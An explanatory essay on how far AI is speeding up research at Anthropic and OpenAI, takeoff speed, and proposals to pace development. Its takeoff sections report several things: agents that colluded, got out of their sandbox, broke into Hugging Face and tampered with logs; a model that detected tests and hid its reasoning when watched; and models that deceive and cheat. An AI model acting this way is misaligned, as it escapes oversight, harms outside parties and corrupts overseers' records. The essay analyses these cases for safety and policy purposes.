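Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, since otherwise they can't test their extra ideas. He calculates that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

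Greenblatt's formula shows how this could happen. If AI doubles effective research labour and Anthropic doubles research compute to match, software progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have raised it by 46%, and the extra compute alone by 37%. The rest of the gain comes from having both, so any way of dividing the credit between them is partly a matter of convention.

An incentive to add compute doesn't show how much Anthropic added. If the company bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI also indirectly caused that part of the acceleration. But separating AI's direct effect from the effect of extra compute matters for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, because if much of the recent speedup needed extra compute, less of it would continue on a fixed stock of hardware. Tadepalli also thinks his result strengthens the case for regulations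 that restrict compute for AI research.

### Why reports of twelvefold productivity are weak evidence

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double the gain staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

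METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that employees put little effort into answering, and that a gain for one person is not the same as a speedup for the whole company. Someone who finishes an analysis in an hour may still wait days for an experiment or a colleague's decision. Employees may also be thinking of the tasks on which AI helps most, or of work they would not have done without it.

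The polls could still be consistent with METR's estimate. Under the labour table's assumptions, a true twelvefold productivity gain would make overall progress about 2.5 times as fast, which is within METR's plausible range. A sixfold gain would make it about 1.8 times as fast, and the progress measurements are too imprecise to distinguish between the two, so they can't show whether productivity really doubled between the polls.

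### Bottlenecks over the next year

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. Without bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns, it sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it isn't confident that it has found them all. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

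This is some evidence that a shortage of experiments or data won't soon stop AI from speeding up research. It is much weaker evidence about whether the feedback loop can sustain itself, because the early months look much the same whether *r*, the return to research effort, is above or below 1. Anthropic's compute supply was also growing during the period METR studied.

People still direct the work. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon become more important. McCandlish summarised METR as thinking that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. So if the doubling is real, it has come before the full automation that the simple models of an explosion assume.

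### The companies' own measures

Anthropic said in its August 2026 public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company was less confident in this conclusion than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate of the acceleration factor in Anthropic's private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found a true factor above 2 plausible. METR used figures in the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Describing such a result publicly as "not yet" 2 is accurate but leaves out how close it is. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid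 slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to the pace of research. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

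The estimate in Anthropic's system cards rose in the autumn. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speedup of at least 1.5, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The 1.7 and 1.9 figures come largely from the same series, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. In September 2026 it reported that the share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The measure tracks automation more directly than benchmark scores do, but it doesn't show how much research has sped up. That also depends on how long people would have taken to do the work Claude led and whether the remaining work becomes a bottleneck.

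Todd, as quoted by Zvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such dates depend heavily on which curve is fitted to the data. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027, while the S-shaped curve through the same points reaches it in October 2026. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last part of the work may be the hardest to hand over.

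In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Such a system can still save time, because if a six-hour task needs one hour of human attention, a researcher can supervise several at once. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning.

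OpenAI credits AI with the smaller part of its models' steep improvement in text prediction in 2026, whereas METR credits AI with most of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. These claims are compatible because AI can account for a small part of the total improvement, which OpenAI was explaining, and a large part of the recent increase in the rate of improvement, which METR was explaining.

### Naam's objection from real research

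In November 2026, Naam argued that AI's performance on real research tasks has grown much more slowly than its benchmark scores. If he is right, a benchmark index could start growing twice as fast without AI becoming useful to researchers any faster.

METR's finding is open to this objection because its estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it extends to broader work. Models have also done badly on some of the more open-ended parts of research, such as designing new evaluations for METR.

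But a benchmark can exaggerate progress without exaggerating acceleration. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, and only half of each gain carries over to real research. Real progress has then gone from 5 points a year to 9.5, so it is still 1.9 times as fast. The acceleration disappears only if benchmarks have become much less representative of real research. If the share that carries over had fallen from half to a quarter, for example, real progress would have slowed slightly, from 5 points a year to 4.75.

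That could happen if developers recently began training much more heavily on tasks that a computer can check. The three public measures on which Epoch AI found that progress had sped up were mostly about programming and mathematics, as Naam's argument predicts. Testing the argument properly would require comparing results on the same kinds of real research tasks before and after October 2025, with the same amount of human help.

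Naam's evidence also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up people, because it is about what AI can do alone. A model that can't choose a good research question may still write the code, run the experiment and find the mistake in someone else's analysis. METR's finding depends mainly on that kind of help, so it can be right even if AI is only slowly getting better at doing research alone. Naam's objection is stronger against forecasts that extend the present acceleration to full automation, because those require AI to do the less clearly specified work too.

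### How forecasters responded

The size of METR's estimate surprised many people who follow the field. Zvi writes that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's low figure is the top of that range. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Zvi changed his view only slightly, towards faster progress and fewer bottlenecks, because he had already taken the companies' earlier warnings seriously.

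Zvi puts the doubling several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in the same month. A doubling is still an early stage in the project's original takeoff forecast, where the median path to superintelligence takes about a year and starts only once AI makes research five times as fast. METR's evidence therefore bears more directly on when that period might begin than on how long it would last.

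Paul Christiano, long the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, now gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slows development. His forecast is about timing and speed, and is consistent with progress that has no jumps.

His 2021 sketch already allowed for a short final phase. In it, the second doubling of research speed took six months and the third took three. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would take 12 months in total. By METR's central estimate, Anthropic was close to the first doubling in October 2026, although AI was responsible for only part of the speedup. Someone who still accepted the sketch could therefore expect extremely fast progress by late 2027 and still believe that progress is continuous.

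Christiano had expected a year of 10% economic growth before any AI catastrophe, which fits less well with such a short schedule. If superintelligence arrived within a year, firms would have little time to adopt weaker systems first, even if each model were only slightly better than the last.

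## What a fast but continuous takeoff would change

If superintelligence arrived within a year and without a jump, people would see weaker versions of each danger before the worst one, but they would have little time to respond. When steps are smaller, people can learn more about the next system from the current one, but in a short takeoff several more steps may go by before anyone can test a model, pass a law or catch up with a rival.

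### How much time a warning gives

Continuous progress should produce warnings like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI ran about 1,200 AI agents on cybersecurity tests, with each agent supposedly cut off from the others. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Nobody was hurt. In his Hinton Lectures that November, Christiano argued that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim for full control.

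METR published its investigation on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. OpenAI paused some training in the meantime, but it began releasing GPT-6 Astra eight days after the findings came out. By 26 November, according to Zvi's *AI #196*, it had also released Astra 6.2. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Some of these releases are probably small improvements, but the interval between them is now about as long as a careful outside investigation takes.

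Legislation takes longer. New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for the most advanced models, became law in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. Between those dates, Anthropic alone announced Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A federal law would need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67, plus 290 votes in the House, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. After the November elections, the Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House.

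The table shows how much progress AI would make during three such responses if development ran faster than before. Progress is measured by how many months or years it would have taken at the earlier rate.

| Response | Time it took | At twice the rate | At 4 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating the Hugging Face attack | 6 weeks | 3 months | 6 months | 14 months |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research | 12 weeks | 6 months | 11 months | 28 months |
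| The RAISE Act, from becoming law to taking effect | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 10 years |

METR estimates that Anthropic's current rate is about twice the earlier one. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if *r* stays between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else limits it.

Those who respond to a danger would have better AI too. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity. Defence is harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

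Christiano predicted in 2018 that by the time extremely powerful AI arrived, everyone would probably be "already freaking out". In a published discussion with him, Yudkowsky replied that Covid came in fairly predictable waves, yet regulators still moved slowly and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories. The record so far supports Christiano's prediction of alarm and Yudkowsky's doubt that institutions would respond quickly. Wiblin cites a finding that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. No federal law limits automated AI development, although more than 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed a letter asking for the means to slow it, as Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

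### Whether safety research can learn from small failures

If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can find a fault in a weak system, fix it and check the fix on the next one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies on this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time for deception would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn a great deal from them, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

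Yudkowsky replies that even if progress is smooth, one system will be the first that could prevail over people. Nobody will have tested safety measures on such a system before, and if the measures fail, there may be no second try. Earlier successes with systems that had no chance of prevailing don't show how a system will behave when it has one. They may even mislead developers. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that partly understands its situation learns to avoid whatever its operators would detect as bad, and they mistake this for good behaviour.

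GPT-6 Astra provides some evidence for both sides. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the model could detect about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, as Yudkowsky would expect. But researchers discovered the problem in a model that couldn't take over, which is the kind of early lesson gradual progress should offer. Rodriguez adds that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

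Small steps make it more likely that a safety method will carry over from one system to the next, but there is still a first attempt, and a shorter takeoff leaves less time to practice before it. If finding and fixing a serious fault takes six months, a five-year takeoff allows ten rounds and a one-year takeoff allows two. Some rounds may also fail because, as Christiano points out, models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly.

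AI could speed up safety research too. But Ord warns that automation may speed up capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside the company, or society's ability to understand what is happening. Chan and colleagues add that people who no longer do the research may lose the expertise to notice its faults.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two developers are three months apart and progress at the same rate. The leader's AI then reaches a level at which it makes development four times faster, and the follower gets to that level three months later. During those three months, the leader makes 12 months of progress at the earlier rate. Once the follower speeds up too, the gap is still three months on the calendar, but it is now worth a year of earlier progress. In general,

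lead in progress = lead in calendar time × speedup.

A year of progress at the earlier pace is roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the follower can't speed up, then after six months the leader has made 24 months of progress at that pace and the follower has made 6, so a 3-month lead has grown to 21 months.

None of this requires a jump. Even if each developer moves in small steps, two developers can be far apart on the same day.

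Kokotajlo argues on similar grounds that a gradual takeoff could still give one actor a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to overcome all the others together. He compares it to the Industrial Revolution, which had many participants and no single sudden leap. If a country would have needed a 30-year technological lead to dominate the rest in the nineteenth century, it would need a lead of between four months and three years if development ran 10 to 100 times faster. Companies or countries could easily be that far apart.

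Christiano argues instead that slightly weaker AI would give its owners almost the same military capabilities, so rivals slightly behind could still defend themselves. Many actors would also have advanced AI by the time the most powerful system appeared.

The disagreement depends on what "slightly weaker" means when progress is fast. Christiano's argument works if rivals are six weeks behind and development runs at twice the earlier rate, because the gap then equals only about three months of progress at the earlier rate. It fails if they are a year behind and development runs ten times faster, because the gap then equals ten years of progress at that rate.

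Followers can also shorten a lead by copying. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. A leader that kept its best systems to itself would prevent much of this copying.

Even a large lead in software might not be decisive immediately, because weapons and supply chains take time to build. Chan and colleagues think a state could still use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. They also warn that rivals who expect to fall hopelessly behind may threaten or attack the leader first, so the danger could begin before anyone has a decisive advantage.

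### What outsiders can see

Companies use new AI systems internally before they release them, so much of AI research could become automated without anyone outside knowing. METR could measure the acceleration at Anthropic only because the company shared scores for unreleased models. GDP may show little effect until much later.

Chan and colleagues propose that companies report standard figures to governments and outside auditors. These would include AI's share of research contributions, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and how research spending is split among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. The spending figures would help economists estimate *r*. Chan and colleagues find that existing laws, including the RAISE Act, either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify what to report. Zvi reports that OpenAI has suggested its perplexity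 series as a measure for pacing development, but the series doesn't capture improvements from later stages of training.

### Proposals to slow the pace

Chan's 21 co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They all want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence comes in, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. One option is to limit how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. They also suggest ways to pause particular research in data centres, and tests of automated research systems on networks with no outside connection.

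Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), this means desks, badges, company computers and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings it merely disliked. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

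Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI followed. Zvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has delivered the full access it promised, because both want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's assessment, which makes his complaint easy to believe.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law in November that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit both the pace of progress and the use of AI to improve AI. His main proposal for the second limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones (quoted by Lifland, 2026, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. It has also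 delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

A waiting period sets a minimum length for each round of self-improvement, and Ord considers that length more important than the size of each gain. Even if training took no time, a developer could complete at most four rounds a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait.

Lifland estimates how much each measure would delay two milestones.

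| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Continuous progress makes such a rule hard to apply, because a developer could make many improvements that are each too small to count. A developer could also save up improvements while it waits, so takeoff would last longer but each step would be larger.

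By the same model, Anthropic's six-week training delay, which Amodei called "very substantial", postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both estimates are much shorter than the delay itself because research continues while the training run is on hold.

### Objections to slowing down

The same effect underlies the worry that a pause would build an overhang. Suppose developers stopped large training runs for a year but kept buying chips and improving their methods. If compute grew fivefold and efficiency tenfold, the first run after the pause could have 50 times the effective compute of the last one before it. Gradual progress would be replaced by one large step, with no intermediate models to learn from. This worry applies less to limits on research itself, such as the caps on compute for AI research that Lifland prefers,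 because fewer unused methods would accumulate. Chips could still accumulate unless developers also bought fewer of them.

Other critics think the proposals are too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that Claude goes through six more generations once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would add only 12 weeks.

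A slowdown also needs rivals to join, but Rodriguez points out that a company that holds back a model risks losing customers, investors and researchers. An agreement among companies could remove that fear, but *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that American antitrust law may treat it as a deal between competitors to restrict output. Infobae reports that Amodei wants the government to grant an exemption. One entrepreneur quoted by Freedom Bunker objects that the largest companies would write the rules and shut others out. Similarly, Chan and colleagues warn that a government could slow every company except a favoured one.

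International limits would be harder to check. Amodei compares a limit on self-improvement to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* replies that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but only in countries that let them in. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

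Slowing down would also delay medical cures and other benefits. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that it would do more good than harm. They would first define the point at which automated research becomes dangerous. The government would then encourage any company that passed that point to move resources to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

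How long the United States could slow down alone depends on its lead over China. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, they could catch up before the extra time ran out. ChinaTalk expects them to slow down as well, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. Anthropic believes that stricter controls on chips and copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, about as long as the slowdown Amodei wants. Lifland thinks safe superintelligence will take many more years of work than any such lead would allow, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China.
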